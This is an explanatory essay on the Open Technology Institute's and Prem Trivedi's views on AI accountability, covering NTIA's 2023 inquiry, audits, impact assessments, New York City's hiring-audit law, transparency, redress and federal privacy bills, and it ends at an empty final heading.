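# Prem Trivedi and the Open Technology Institute on AI Accountability: Audits, Impact Assessments, Transparency and Redress

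## Trivedi, OTI and the 2023 federal inquiry into AI accountability

Prem M. Trivedi is a lawyer who directs the Open Technology Institute (OTI), a technology policy program at the Washington think tank New America. Part of OTI's work concerns AI accountability, meaning arrangements that require those who build or use an AI system to provide evidence about it and to face consequences if it causes harm or their claims about it prove false. In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked the public how such arrangements should work and received more than 1,440 comments. The inquiry was mostly about audits and assessments of AI systems, but it also addressed what companies should disclose and what people can do if an AI system harms them.

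### Trivedi and his organisation

New America's *Who We Are* page listed Trivedi as OTI's director in April 2026. Many older pages, including Tech Policy Press' *Prem Trivedi* profile, give his title as policy director. He held that post by 25 March 2024, when Open Technology Institute's *OTI Joins Civil Society Organizations and Academics in Urging the Commerce Department* (2024) included a statement in his name. He was probably promoted in late 2025 or after, since Lilian Coral, a New America vice president, was still signing as head of OTI in September 2025.

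His start date is harder to determine. According to American University Washington College of Law's *Prem M. Trivedi* profile, he was a public policy advisor at Meta from December 2018 to February 2022, where he helped set the company's privacy priorities and advised its product teams, so he joined OTI between then and the March 2024 statement. Before Meta he was a lawyer at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency whose work covers counterterrorism, technology and civil liberties. He has a Harvard law degree and has taught technology policy at Georgetown University.

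OTI was founded before the current debate about AI, and most of its work has been on other subjects. In its anniversary report, the Open Technology Institute (2025) traces its origin to 2009, when a team of mostly technologists helped communities build their own wireless networks. After 2014 it moved from writing software to advocacy in Washington, on subjects such as net neutrality, surveillance law and the price of broadband. Much of that advocacy involved getting companies to disclose information. OTI proposed a "nutrition label" for internet service in 2009, and the labels reached consumers in April 2024. It also helped to write the Santa Clara Principles, a set of standards for how online platforms should report on the content they remove. OTI's account of its own influence is generous, but it does show that the organisation had long worked on transparency, one of the four mechanisms,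 before it took up AI.

Two of OTI's connections are relevant to weighing its views on corporate accountability, though they don't show what it argued. OTI lists Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its supporters over fifteen years, along with the Ford and MacArthur foundations and several government bodies. Alan Davidson, who became OTI's director in 2014, was later the administrator of NTIA, the agency that ran the inquiry.

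### What NTIA asked

NTIA published its request for comment in the Federal Register (2023) on 13 April 2023 and gave the public until 12 June to reply. The agency is the President's principal adviser on telecommunications and information policy. It does not regulate AI, so the inquiry could produce at most a report with recommendations. Only Congress, a state, or a regulator with its own powers could impose duties on companies.

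The request's central term was "assurance", meaning reliable evidence, given to people outside a company, that its AI system is legal, effective and safe. Its 34 numbered questions fall into six groups:

| Questions | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1–8 | What accountability is for, and how its goals may conflict |
| 9–14 | Models to borrow from, such as financial auditing |
| 15–19 | Who along the supply chain should answer for a system, and at what stage |
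| 20–23 | Records, access for outside examiners, and how to communicate results |
| 24–29 | Obstacles, including trade secrets, cost and missing standards |
| 30–34 | What government should require, fund or encourage |

Nearly all of NTIA's questions touched on audits and assessments. Transparency to affected people came up in question 3(e) and received some further attention in the fourth group of questions. Redress took up half a line in question 3(g), where NTIA listed "adequate means of contestation and redress" among goals that accountability measures might serve. Respondents who wanted to write mainly about injured people had to fit the subject in under other questions. One possible place was question 1(e), which asked whether accountability practices can have a meaningful impact without legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds.

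Little of this was new to regulation. The request cited 2011 Federal Reserve guidance that called on banks to have "objective, informed parties" examine their models, and a New York City law requiring bias audits of some automated hiring tools. Some respondents thought NTIA had still underrated existing accountability mechanisms. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration* request, which several free-market groups co-signed, objected that society already has such mechanisms and that they will apply to AI. It asked the agency to identify any sustained market failures before proposing action.

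Four days after the deadline, NTIA (2023) counted roughly 1,447 comments. NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024) attributes about 1,250 to individuals writing for themselves and about 175 to organisations or people writing in an institutional capacity, so the total overstates how much organised argument there was. Industry supplied some 48% of the institutional comments, advocacy nonprofits like OTI 37% (about 65 submissions) and research bodies 15%. The inquiry's report called for mandatory independent audits of high-risk systems, as Axios' *NTIA calls for high risk AI audits* (2024) reported. A high-risk system is one whose errors can seriously harm people's rights, safety, or access to things such as work, housing or credit.

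### Four mechanisms and one refused flat

NTIA noted in its request that official and academic documents use "audit" and "assessment" differently, with no standard definition. Often an assessment is a company's own review of its system and an audit is an outsider's check against accepted benchmarks, but either term may refer to work done by the company or by an outsider. The definitions below follow the more common usage.

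| Mechanism | What it is | Who acts | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | A documented study of whom a system may affect and how | Usually the developer or the deployer | Before use |
| Audit | An examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria | An examiner, who is independent if not part of the organisation under examination | Usually once the system exists, once or repeatedly |
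| Transparency | Giving information about a system to users, affected people, researchers, regulators or the public | The developer and the deployer | At any stage |
| Redress | A way for a harmed person to have a decision corrected or to obtain compensation | The harmed person asks; a company, regulator or court decides | After the harm |

Tenant screening shows how much they differ. Suppose a woman applies for a flat, and the landlord sends her details to a screening company whose software turns credit, court and rental records into a score. Her score falls below the landlord's cut-off, so he refuses her. Suppose also that the software has two faults. It has added the eviction of another person with the same name to her file, and it scores applicants from one ethnic group lower, on average, than equally reliable applicants from another. The example is invented, but NTIA's request cited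 a January 2023 Justice Department filing in a lawsuit over algorithm-based tenant screening, and the Center for Democracy & Technology (2023), a civil-liberties nonprofit, pointed the agency to its own work on the practice.

An impact assessment would have come before the software scored anybody. The screening company, as the developer, would have written down whose applications the system would rank, which records it would use and what would happen to someone if a record were wrong. Done well, this might have exposed the danger of matching people by name alone. The company could then have required a date of birth as well, and the woman would never have had the problem. Once the landlord has refused her, the assessment can do little for her, except perhaps as evidence that the company knew of the risk. It also depends on a company being willing to write down unwelcome facts about its own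 product.

An auditor looks at many applicants together. One criterion, which NTIA's request mentions in connection with hiring tools, is the four-fifths rule from US employment practice, which treats a selection rate for one group below four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group as a warning sign of discrimination. If the same rule were applied to housing, and 60% of applicants from one group cleared the cut-off but only 42% from the other, the ratio would be 0.7 and the system would fail. An audit like this can catch the ethnic disparity, but it will almost certainly miss the stray eviction, because one wrong file hardly changes a group's selection rate. An audit of the records' accuracy might find that 3% of files contain somebody else's data, but it still wouldn't tell this applicant that hers is one of them.

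What an audit can find also depends on how much the auditor can see. The Federal Register notice distinguishes "black box" audits, which outsiders conduct without the company's help, from "white box" audits, for which the company opens its models and processes. In a black box audit, a researcher might submit invented applicants who differ in one respect and compare their scores, which can reveal a disparity but seldom its cause. NTIA also relayed commentators' warning that too narrow an audit can create a "false sense" of assurance. For example, the screening software could pass a four-fifths test on sex, and the company could advertise that result while the ethnic disparity remained.

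Transparency lets the woman find out that there is something to dispute. If the landlord writes only that her application was unsuccessful, she may never learn that a score existed. If he tells her that he used one and names the company, she knows whom to ask. If the company then shows her the records behind the score, she can spot the eviction at once, which no auditor was likely to do. Information meant for other readers, such as a published error rate, is useful to a researcher or a regulator but does much less for her, because it leaves her file unchanged. Even the best notice does not get her the flat. NTIA wrote in 2024, "Disclosure alone does not make an AI actor accountable." It treated disclosure as an input whose effect depends on liability rules, regulation and what customers can do with the information.

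Of the four mechanisms, only redress addresses her own case. She can ask the company to delete the eviction and the landlord to reconsider, and if they refuse, she may be able to complain to a regulator or sue. Contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to challenge an automated decision, depends on whether she has the time, money and knowledge to do this. Redress may also come too late, because the landlord may have let the flat to someone else by the time the company corrects her file, and she can then get compensation at best. Correcting her file also leaves the name-matching rule in place for the next applicant, unless a court or regulator orders a change to the system.

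A further difficulty affects all four, because the landlord and the company can each shift responsibility to the other. The landlord can reply that the score came from the company, and the company can reply that the landlord chose the cut-off and made the decision. NTIA recognised in its request that when responsibility is split along a chain of developers and customers, an auditor has to decide whose data and decisions to examine. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (2023) advised the agency to plan for multiple, overlapping mechanisms. The case of the refused flat supports this advice, because the audit that finds the disparity and the notice that reveals the false eviction deal with different faults, and neither leads to a repair unless someone has the power to demand one.

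### What OTI and Trivedi put on record

No OTI submission to the 2023 inquiry, alone or with other groups, has been found, so it is not known whether OTI made one. Its position has to be inferred from other documents: a 2021 report by Spandana Singh and Leila Doty, OTI's letter, statement and comments of March 2024, and its September 2025 anniversary report. The anniversary report's timeline includes OTI's work with NTIA in 2024 but no accountability filing in 2023. This is weak evidence that OTI did not take part, because the timeline lists only selected successes.

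The 2024 comments, which are easy to mistake for the missing filing, belong to a separate NTIA inquiry into foundation models with widely available weights. OTI submitted them on 27 March 2024, the day the agency published its accountability report. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run or modify it. The comments (Open Technology Institute, 2024) respond largely to questions 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 of the 2024 inquiry, which are numbered separately from the 34 questions in the 2023 inquiry.

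Their subject still overlaps with accountability. In its notice *OTI Urges NTIA to Encourage the Development of a Strong Open-Source AI* (2024), OTI says it asked the government to study marginal risk, meaning the risk a technology adds beyond what existing alternatives already make possible, and to describe harms specifically. It wanted common requirements for all foundation models, however open or closed, and a liability regime for software security that would not discourage open development. It also asked officials to consider the full range of national security and foreign policy aims before taking sweeping action. These positions concern whom rules should cover and how officials should justify them, but they do not amount to a scheme of audits or appeals for someone in the refused tenant's position.

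The March 2024 statement is Trivedi's own, made on OTI's behalf when it joined 46 civil society organisations and academics in urging Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to protect openness and transparency in AI. The letter was the coalition's, the comments submitted two days later were OTI's, and the anniversary report, whose opening letter Coral signed, was also institutional. Project Syndicate's *Prem Trivedi* page lists an article he and Coral wrote together in January 2025, but it is about a Texas law on checking the ages of internet users. Singh and Doty wrote the 2021 report, which deals directly with audits and impact assessments. Trivedi was still at Meta when it came out, so it is evidence of what OTI had argued before he arrived but does not by itself show what he thinks.

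## The case for audits and impact assessments

OTI broadly argues that some AI systems can do people serious harm, that developers often release them with little or no testing, and that outsiders cannot see how they work. It concludes that someone should test these systems before anyone relies on them, keep testing them afterwards, hold them to a standard strict enough to stop a release, and publish enough of the results for others to check.

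Without a 2023 filing to draw on, this section bases the argument on three older documents by Spandana Singh, then a policy analyst at OTI. *Cracking Open the Black Box* (Singh and Doty, 2021) surveys the main ways of making high-risk systems fairer and more open. Singh also signed OTI's letter on a June 2021 draft about AI bias from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards. *Regulating Platform Algorithms*, Singh's undated brief for American and European lawmakers, deals with internet platforms. It discusses bills on housing and credit, but applying its proposals to hiring or tenant screening is an extrapolation.

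### What OTI proposed

The Open Technology Institute's strictest demand in the NIST letter was for guidelines or legislation requiring developers to test high-risk systems before deployment, because some developers were in effect using deployment as the test. It defined high-risk systems circularly, as those that pose "high risks" to fundamental rights and freedoms, and acknowledged that people still disagreed about the term. It gave a credit algorithm as an example of a system with consequential effects.

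OTI wanted all AI systems to be evaluated continuously after deployment, whatever their risk. A system that looked harmless at launch can change as it learns, or be used in a setting where nobody tested it. That is a good reason to check occasionally whether a low-risk system is still low-risk, but a weaker one for evaluating every spam filter continuously. The letter doesn't specify how much evaluation a low-risk system would need.

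Developers would do most of the examining that the letter proposes, so it is mainly impact assessment rather than independent audit. The brief covers outside examiners in more detail. Singh observed that lawmakers were proposing external evaluations with little guidance on who could carry them out. Neither American nor European lawmakers had paid to train independent examiners, or backed credentials and codes of conduct for them. She also noted that a draft European law, the Digital Services Act, would have the largest platforms pay for their own audits, but she didn't discuss how this might affect auditors' independence. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) warns that conflicts of interest can compromise third-party audits of algorithms, as they have compromised audits of companies' environmental and social records.

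OTI's boldest proposal in the letter was that NIST provide clear indicators of when a high-risk system may or may not go ahead. OTI added that for some uses "no risk-mitigation will be enough". Under this scheme a bad result would block a release, which is more than most audit laws provide. But OTI didn't propose any indicators itself, such as an error rate above which a lender could not use a credit algorithm.

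Singh praised the draft Digital Services Act for making platforms give auditors all the relevant data while binding the auditors to protect trade secrets, and she urged the United States to do the same. Racial data is harder to obtain, though auditors need it to find out whether a system treats racial groups differently. Companies can infer people's race from other data, which OTI considered unreliable, or ask them, which OTI thought inappropriate while the country had no comprehensive privacy law to protect the answers. In the letter, OTI acknowledged that some civil rights groups wanted companies to collect racial data so that auditors could check for discrimination, and it left NIST to balance these concerns. This is a gap in OTI's case, because discrimination audits need the data that OTI did not want companies to gather. Singh's brief suggests passing federal privacy legislation first,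 but the audit proposal would then depend on a separate law that is difficult to pass.

The last element is publication. Singh objected that very few of the bills requiring evaluations would make platforms share the findings with researchers or the public, and she thought this limited their effectiveness. The letter asks developers of medium- and high-risk systems to define the intended uses, identify situations where the system could give harmful or inaccurate results, and publish a basic explanation of how it works.

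Singh and Doty's main conclusion was that policymakers should pay more attention to how the mechanisms can work "in concert". Singh's brief more specifically recommends adopting privacy protections alongside transparency rules and independent oversight, and calls for guidance on how audits and the different kinds of assessment fit together. Presumably, the mechanisms are meant to support one another. An impact assessment records what the developer expects the system to do and to whom, which gives an auditor something to test. Publication lets researchers look for what the auditor missed. Appeals reveal individual errors, which the developer can take into account in the next assessment.

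This position is harder to attack than a defence of audits alone, because showing that audits miss individual errors doesn't refute it. It is also harder to test, because a supporter can blame the failure of any audit law on the lack of a companion measure. And combining measures is only safer than relying on one if they don't all fail for the same reason.

### The missing standards

When OTI made these proposals, there was little agreement on what an AI audit was. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a survey of AI auditors by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), quotes Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, as saying that "AI auditing isn't really a thing at this point". Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu, in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, also write that "algorithmic audit" has no settled meaning.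 Two auditors could therefore examine the same system for different harms, and a company could advertise whichever report it preferred.

OTI largely agreed. Singh put the lack of guidance first among the problems lawmakers had to solve. She wanted evaluations that would give comparable results for similar platforms and suggested that NIST could lead the work. In January 2023, NIST published a risk management framework that endorses independent audits. Because companies are free to ignore that framework, as the AI Now Institute stresses, OTI had a sensible plan for getting a standard but still lacked one.

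New York City's hiring law gives some idea of how much a standard would help, because the city did specify what auditors must measure.

### Local Law 144 and the impact ratio

Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies in the city from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to its *AEDT FAQ*.

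The required measure is the impact ratio, the figure behind the four-fifths rule: a group's selection rate divided by the most successful group's. Suppose a tool advances 40% of the women who apply and 60% of the men. The women's impact ratio is

0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67

which is below the rule's 0.80 benchmark. The calculation is simple and any two auditors with the same data will agree on it. It also leaves out most of what one would want to know.

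The ratio does not show how many people applied. If there were five women and five men, the tool advanced two women and three men, and one more woman would have brought the ratio to 1. If there were a thousand of each, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap. The ratio also does not show whether the tool picks good candidates. A tool that chose people at random would score close to 1, and one that rejected the best-qualified women in favour of weaker ones could score exactly 1. An employer could also raise the ratio without interviewing any more women. If the tool advanced only 50% of the men, the ratio would be 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80.

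The result of an audit can depend on which part of the hiring process the auditor measures. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole process around it. Suppose the software and the interviews that follow each have an impact ratio of 0.82 for women. Each stage passes the four-fifths test, but the ratios multiply, so the whole process has a ratio of 0.67 (0.82 × 0.82) and fails.

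The required tests also cover only sex and race or ethnicity, so a tool that screened out older or disabled applicants could pass. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, found further problems with demographic coverage and data reliability. They work at Eticas.ai, a firm that built software for these audits, so they have both a commercial interest in the audits and direct experience of them.

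Finally, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that Local Law 144 imposes no obligation on an employer whose audit finds a disparity. The employer can publish its ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, unless somebody brings a case under ordinary discrimination law. OTI's indicators for blocking a deployment would fill this gap, but nobody has written them.

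### What happened when the law took effect

Researchers from Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports tested the law from a job seeker's perspective. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked what 391 employers had posted. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

An employer has to publish an audit only if it uses a tool that the law covers, and the employer decides whether it does, so these figures don't show that 95% of employers were breaking the law. The law firm Fisher Phillips describes the main way to avoid the requirement, which is to make sure that human managers play the predominant role in a decision. The employer can then say that the law does not apply. When an investigator finds no audit, the employer may have no covered tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt,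 or may be violating the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. Consumer Reports' *New Research* adds that even where notices and audits exist, job seekers can't realistically be expected to find or use them.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits government bodies, later examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the review in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's compliance checks. According to AI Audits USA, the department had reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance in the same group. Nobody had established that these were violations, and one company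 might account for several of them. Still, the gap suggests that the city's low count reflected weak checking more than good behaviour by employers.

According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department failed partly because it had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. Those employers are the most likely to be violating the law. DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits, reports in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the recommendations.

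Local Law 144 is limited evidence against OTI's position because it falls well short of what Singh proposed. It has no threshold for stopping a deployment, and the city lacked a reliable way to find out who was using the tools. Its record mainly shows that a precise metric and an independent auditor are not enough.

It does more to undermine the idea that accountability mechanisms protect people better in combination. The New York law combines an audit, publication and a notice to the candidate, but all three depend on the employer deciding that the law covers its tool, so an employer that decides otherwise avoids all three. In its documents, OTI discusses at length the need to define high-risk systems, but it doesn't say who should classify a particular company's system. If the company classifies its own, the New York problem is likely to recur.

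### The objection that audits protect the companies

In a 2023 critique, the AI Now Institute makes a more basic objection, that audits risk "entrenching power within the tech industry". This objection would apply even to a well-enforced audit law. Audits, impact assessments and data-access rules all prescribe procedures without changing the business model, so a rich company can treat them as a cost of doing business. Large companies also develop the methods. Microsoft, Google, IBM and others have released their own auditing tools or templates, and the consultancy Deloitte proposed using its own methodology for European platform audits because the law did not specify one. Lawmakers focus on audits instead of firm prohibitions, and the work of finding harms falls to researchers and affected communities, who have the least money for it.

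The evidence for the first half of this is good, since the companies announced their tools publicly. The evidence that industry welcomes audit rules is thinner. The AI Now Institute quotes a US Chamber of Commerce official who told Congress in 2022 that the Chamber supported voluntary frameworks like NIST's, but who also called prescriptive regulation premature. His statement shows support for voluntary rules, not for a mandatory audit that could stop a product launch. To support the claim that audits displace stronger measures, the critique would need an example of a stronger measure that failed because lawmakers had chosen audits, and it gives none. In a later essay, AI Now describes a more concrete way this could happen, in which Congress passes a law that sets basic disclosure duties and prevents states from requiring anything stricter.

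The AI Now Institute does not oppose all examination, and it contrasts open-ended audits with inspections in which a regulator investigates a specific breach, as the Australian competition authority did in its case over the travel site Trivago's algorithms. In such a case, the regulator has a defined legal standard and can question executives as well as test software. AI Now had earlier proposed impact assessments for algorithms that governments use, and Singh's brief lists it among the organisations whose evaluation frameworks lawmakers could draw on.

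*Against AI Half Measures* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from legal theory. It answers NTIA's question 1(e) by arguing that accountability practices can't have a meaningful effect without enforceable standards, because companies change their conduct only when the law gives them a reason to.

No OTI document answers the entrenchment argument directly, and Singh's three texts appear to predate the 2023 critique, though they contain parts of an answer. OTI said that accountability measures would be "meaningless" for a system that is inherently too dangerous, and it wanted such systems kept off the market, the kind of firm prohibition AI Now favours. It asked NIST to help smaller developers with the cost of oversight, so that the burden would not fall hardest on the large companies' competitors. Singh also urged the government to enforce existing civil rights laws against platforms. None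 of this deals with companies designing the tests they will have to pass. OTI's proposal would meet AI Now's objection fairly well if regulators wrote binding thresholds, but rather badly if they left them to industry.

### Audit and assessment duties in late 2026

Few of these duties are producing evidence yet.

| Law | What it examines | Examiner | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Hiring and promotion tools | Independent auditor, yearly | In force, with better enforcement promised |
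| Colorado's 2024 AI law | High-risk systems that help decide about individuals | The company using the system | Start postponed to 30 June 2026; later status unconfirmed |
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems | Often the provider itself | High-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Independent auditor, yearly | Signed July 2026; audits start in 2028 |

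Colorado's law was the closest American match to OTI's letter. As passed in 2024, it required companies using high-risk systems in areas such as housing, employment and credit to complete impact assessments at least yearly. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. It is unconfirmed whether the law then took effect in its original form, so it offers no evidence yet on whether compulsory assessments work. The European dates come from The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In New York, the New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders research into how automated employment tools affect employees, which could fill some of the gaps that impact ratios leave.

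The Illinois law, SB 315, instead applies to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies. According to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the policy group ARI's blueprint for federal legislation, three states have laws on frontier developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which these companies explain how they manage severe risks.

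An audit of a frontier developer examines an organisation, while an audit under Local Law 144 examines a tool that sorts applicants. A developer could pass the Illinois audit even if a landlord used software built on its model to turn away qualified tenants, and a hiring tool with a perfect impact ratio could run on a model whose maker has poor security. Singh's documents are almost entirely about systems that affect people's rights, opportunities or what they see online, and none proposes auditing a frontier developer as a company. The Illinois law does require repeated examination, as OTI prefers, and it requires an outsider to do it, which OTI's letter does not.

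## The case for transparency and redress

Audits mainly inform regulators, researchers and the companies themselves. OTI's case for transparency and redress has more to do with the people a system makes decisions about. The nearest substitute for an OTI filing in NTIA's 2023 accountability inquiry is its comments to another NTIA inquiry, on privacy, equity and civil rights. OTI submitted them on 6 March 2023, five weeks before the accountability request came out. In *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, Morar (2023) argued that transparency has to serve several audiences. Ordinary users need a plain account of what a system does, while researchers and journalists need technical detail and testing tools, with safeguards for people's privacy.

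Morar took ten legal demands from a 2019 letter that OTI and 26 civil society organisations sent to congressional leaders. The signatories wanted simple privacy notices for consumers, full annual reports for researchers and regulators, and freedom for researchers to test platforms for discrimination. They also wanted individuals to be able to see, correct and delete their personal data and any inferences drawn from it, and to sue companies that broke the rules.

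These rights would let the woman in the tenant-screening example find the stray eviction and have it removed. She could probably demand to see her score too, since it is an inference from data. It is less clear whether she could "correct" the score, because an unflattering prediction based on accurate records isn't an error in the usual sense.

### The argument from openness

A year later, Trivedi and his OTI colleague Nat Meysenburg responded to NTIA's inquiry into open foundation models. In *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024) argued that the benefits of open models outweigh the risks, partly because openness supports accountability. They reason that open models reveal more about how they work, and that people who can examine a model's methods, criteria, code and data are better able to find out why it produced a result. Someone who knows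 why a decision went against her is, in turn, better able to challenge it. They also expect competition from open models to push closed developers to disclose more, though they give no example of this happening.

They describe openness as a gradient with at least five ingredients: code, weights, the licence, information about training data and methods, and information about harmful downstream effects. Their illustrative ranking puts Mixtral and LLaMA at the top, ChatGPT and Gemini lower down, and many companies' internal systems at the bottom. Tenant-screening software probably belongs near the bottom too. This is a problem for the argument. People most need to contest decisions when software sorts tenants or job applicants, but competition from open chatbots gives the makers of that software little reason to reveal anything, because the landlords and employers who buy it aren't looking for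 published code.

The coalition letter of 25 March 2024 doesn't fill this gap, at least in the passages that Trivedi and Meysenburg quote. The signatories say that open-source software is worth more than $8 trillion and is part of 96% of commercial software. They also ask officials to compare the disinformation risk of open models with what people can already do using closed models or Photoshop. In his statement on the letter for the Open Technology Institute, Trivedi adds a worry that closed models will repeat the concentration of power seen on the internet. These are reasons not to restrict open models, but they don't address how a person harmed by one could get an answer.

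### What it takes to contest a decision

*Challenging the Machine* describes contestability in government as a right to know why an agency is making a decision and an opportunity to challenge it. Trivedi and Meysenburg focus mostly on the right to know why. They rely for the link to contestability on *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), which followed a January 2024 workshop of officials, technology companies, academics and advocates.

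They take from Landau and colleagues the point that a challenge can depend on seeing a model's methods, criteria, code or data. The original point is more conditional, because Landau and colleagues think advocates may need such access especially when an agency has failed to justify an outcome in terms the affected person can understand. A good explanation would therefore often make the access unnecessary. Landau and colleagues also warn that contestability is "more than just transparency" and that no single practice can secure it.

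Their list of ways an automated decision can go wrong helps explain the warning. The table applies the list to the refused flat, with some invented details.

| Source of the error | In the tenant's case | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate, biased or irrelevant training data | The software scores one ethnic group too low | The training data, or tests on many applicants |
| Rules that do not reflect the law or policy | The software counts records that the law says to ignore | The code, or a description of the criteria |
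| Wrong data about the individual | Her file contains someone else's eviction | Her own file |
| A person misreading the output | The landlord takes "check by hand" to mean "refuse" | The landlord's account of his decision |
| Chance error in a system working as designed | Her file is accurate but the prediction is wrong | Other evidence, such as a previous landlord's reference |

An open model would help with biased training data and unlawful rules. It would do almost nothing about the other errors, because a model's weights don't show what is in a person's file or what the landlord was thinking.

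Open models have an advantage for redress that Trivedi and Meysenburg don't mention. Landau and colleagues insist that an agency must be able to reproduce a decision when someone challenges it, getting the same outputs from the same inputs. This requires careful records of each version of the system. A company that runs its own copy of an open model can keep that copy unchanged for years. If it rents access to a closed model, the supplier may have altered or withdrawn the model by the time anyone complains, unless the contract prevents this.

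A larger problem is that the recommendations concern government. An American agency that cuts someone's benefits often owes her due process, including notice she can understand and a chance to be heard, so Landau and colleagues can treat contestability as a legal requirement and concentrate on how to meet it. They would extend that requirement to private companies whose systems the government uses, such as credit scorers. A private landlord owes nobody constitutional due process, and Trivedi and Meysenburg don't address the difference. The right to an answer about a private decision has to come from a statute. The Fair Credit Reporting Act already provides part of that right. A landlord who refuses an applicant because of a screening report must tell her which company provided it, and she can then see her file and dispute mistakes.

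### From information to a remedy

*A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recounts a Connecticut lawsuit against the tenant-screening company CoreLogic. A mother had asked for her disabled son to move into her rented home, and her request was refused on the basis of the company's CrimSAFE software. According to the paper, the lack of transparency kept the son in a nursing home for a year longer than necessary. That probably overstates how much an explanation would have helped. Even if the mother had received a full description of the software on the day of the refusal, she would have needed someone with the authority to reverse the decision. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), on public defenders who face AI in court, draws a related distinction between information that supports a challenge and practices such as human intervention.

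General disclosure doesn't tell an applicant that software was used to decide her case. Landau and colleagues want agencies to notify each person whose case an automated process decided, in whole or in part. OTI has written more about another kind of notice, the privacy policy. In *Statement of Prem M. Trivedi*, his May 2024 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Trivedi (2024) argued that reading the policies people encounter in a year would take hundreds of hours and that most Americans click "agree" without reading them. He concluded that this is neither meaningful notice nor meaningful consent. His criticism applies less to notices about individual decisions, because someone who has just lost a flat has a good reason to read one page about why.

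OTI and 33 other public interest organisations have also endorsed principles, quoted by Morar, that would give individuals a way to obtain the information they need to prove discrimination. The tenant's own file would not be enough, because she would have to show how the software treated other applicants. An audit report might provide that information.

Neither Morar's comments nor those of March 2024 propose a right to have a person reconsider an automated decision. Correcting a person's file can remove a stray eviction record, but it can't fix a wrong prediction made from accurate data. Landau and colleagues address this case by insisting that people be able to present relevant evidence the software never considered. For example, if the legal test for a benefit is "medical necessity", a patient must be free to prove it with facts outside the program's criteria.

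OTI has a clearer position on lawsuits. The 2019 signatories wanted individuals to be able to sue because marginalised communities historically could not rely on government to protect them. Morar supported this as a backstop for harms that regulators and state attorneys general miss. He wanted financial and procedural limits to deter frivolous suits, along with either an agency's authorisation or an intent requirement. The intent requirement is a weak spot. It could defeat the tenant's claim, since the company never meant to put a stranger's eviction in her file, and the ethnic disparity may also be accidental. Morar himself writes that algorithms are likely to cause unintended discrimination.

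### Federal privacy law

OTI wanted a federal privacy law to provide most of these rights. Trivedi told the Senate that stronger privacy and data security protections were "a key foundation of responsibly regulating artificial intelligence". He put data minimisation at the centre of these protections. Under this rule, companies may collect, use, share and keep only the data they need for a product or service, which makes protecting privacy the company's job rather than the individual's. The rule would help less with the false eviction, because a screening company can plausibly say that it needs eviction records.

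Minimisation also makes decisions harder to contest, because a company that promptly deletes its inputs can't reproduce a decision when somebody disputes it. The conflict looks manageable, since Trivedi would allow some further purposes, such as security and fraud prevention, and a law could add record-keeping until the deadline for a challenge passes.

OTI was prepared to compromise on preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. The 2019 signatories wanted states to be able to pass stricter rules, and opposed preemption of state civil rights laws "under any circumstances". Morar still backed the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022, while admitting that it might not satisfy concerns about preemption or the right to sue. He judged it the closest the country had come to substantive change.

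Congress did not pass that bill. Its successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, appeared in April 2024. In the Open Technology Institute's *OTI Welcomes the New Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill* (2024), Morar counted civil rights protections and a private right of action among the "necessary pillars" of privacy law. He noted that the new bill strengthened both the right to sue and preemption. According to New America's *Cybersecurity Leaders Express Reserved Support for American Privacy Rights Act* (2024), Trivedi praised the bill's civil rights and data access provisions but objected to moving authority from the Federal Communications Commission to the Federal Trade Commission, which he thought less specialised in regulating service providers.

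That bill failed too, and the next major proposal was further from OTI's demands. A House Republican introduced the SECURE Data Act on 22 April 2026 (Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, 2026, *SECURE Data Act*). It would broadly preempt state privacy laws (Kerry, 2026, *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round*). Before the bill's release, PYMNTS relayed a report that the draft closely followed Kentucky's privacy statute, which gives individuals no right to sue. A federal law on those terms would go against two of the ten demands in the 2019 letter.

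### One baseline for all foundation models

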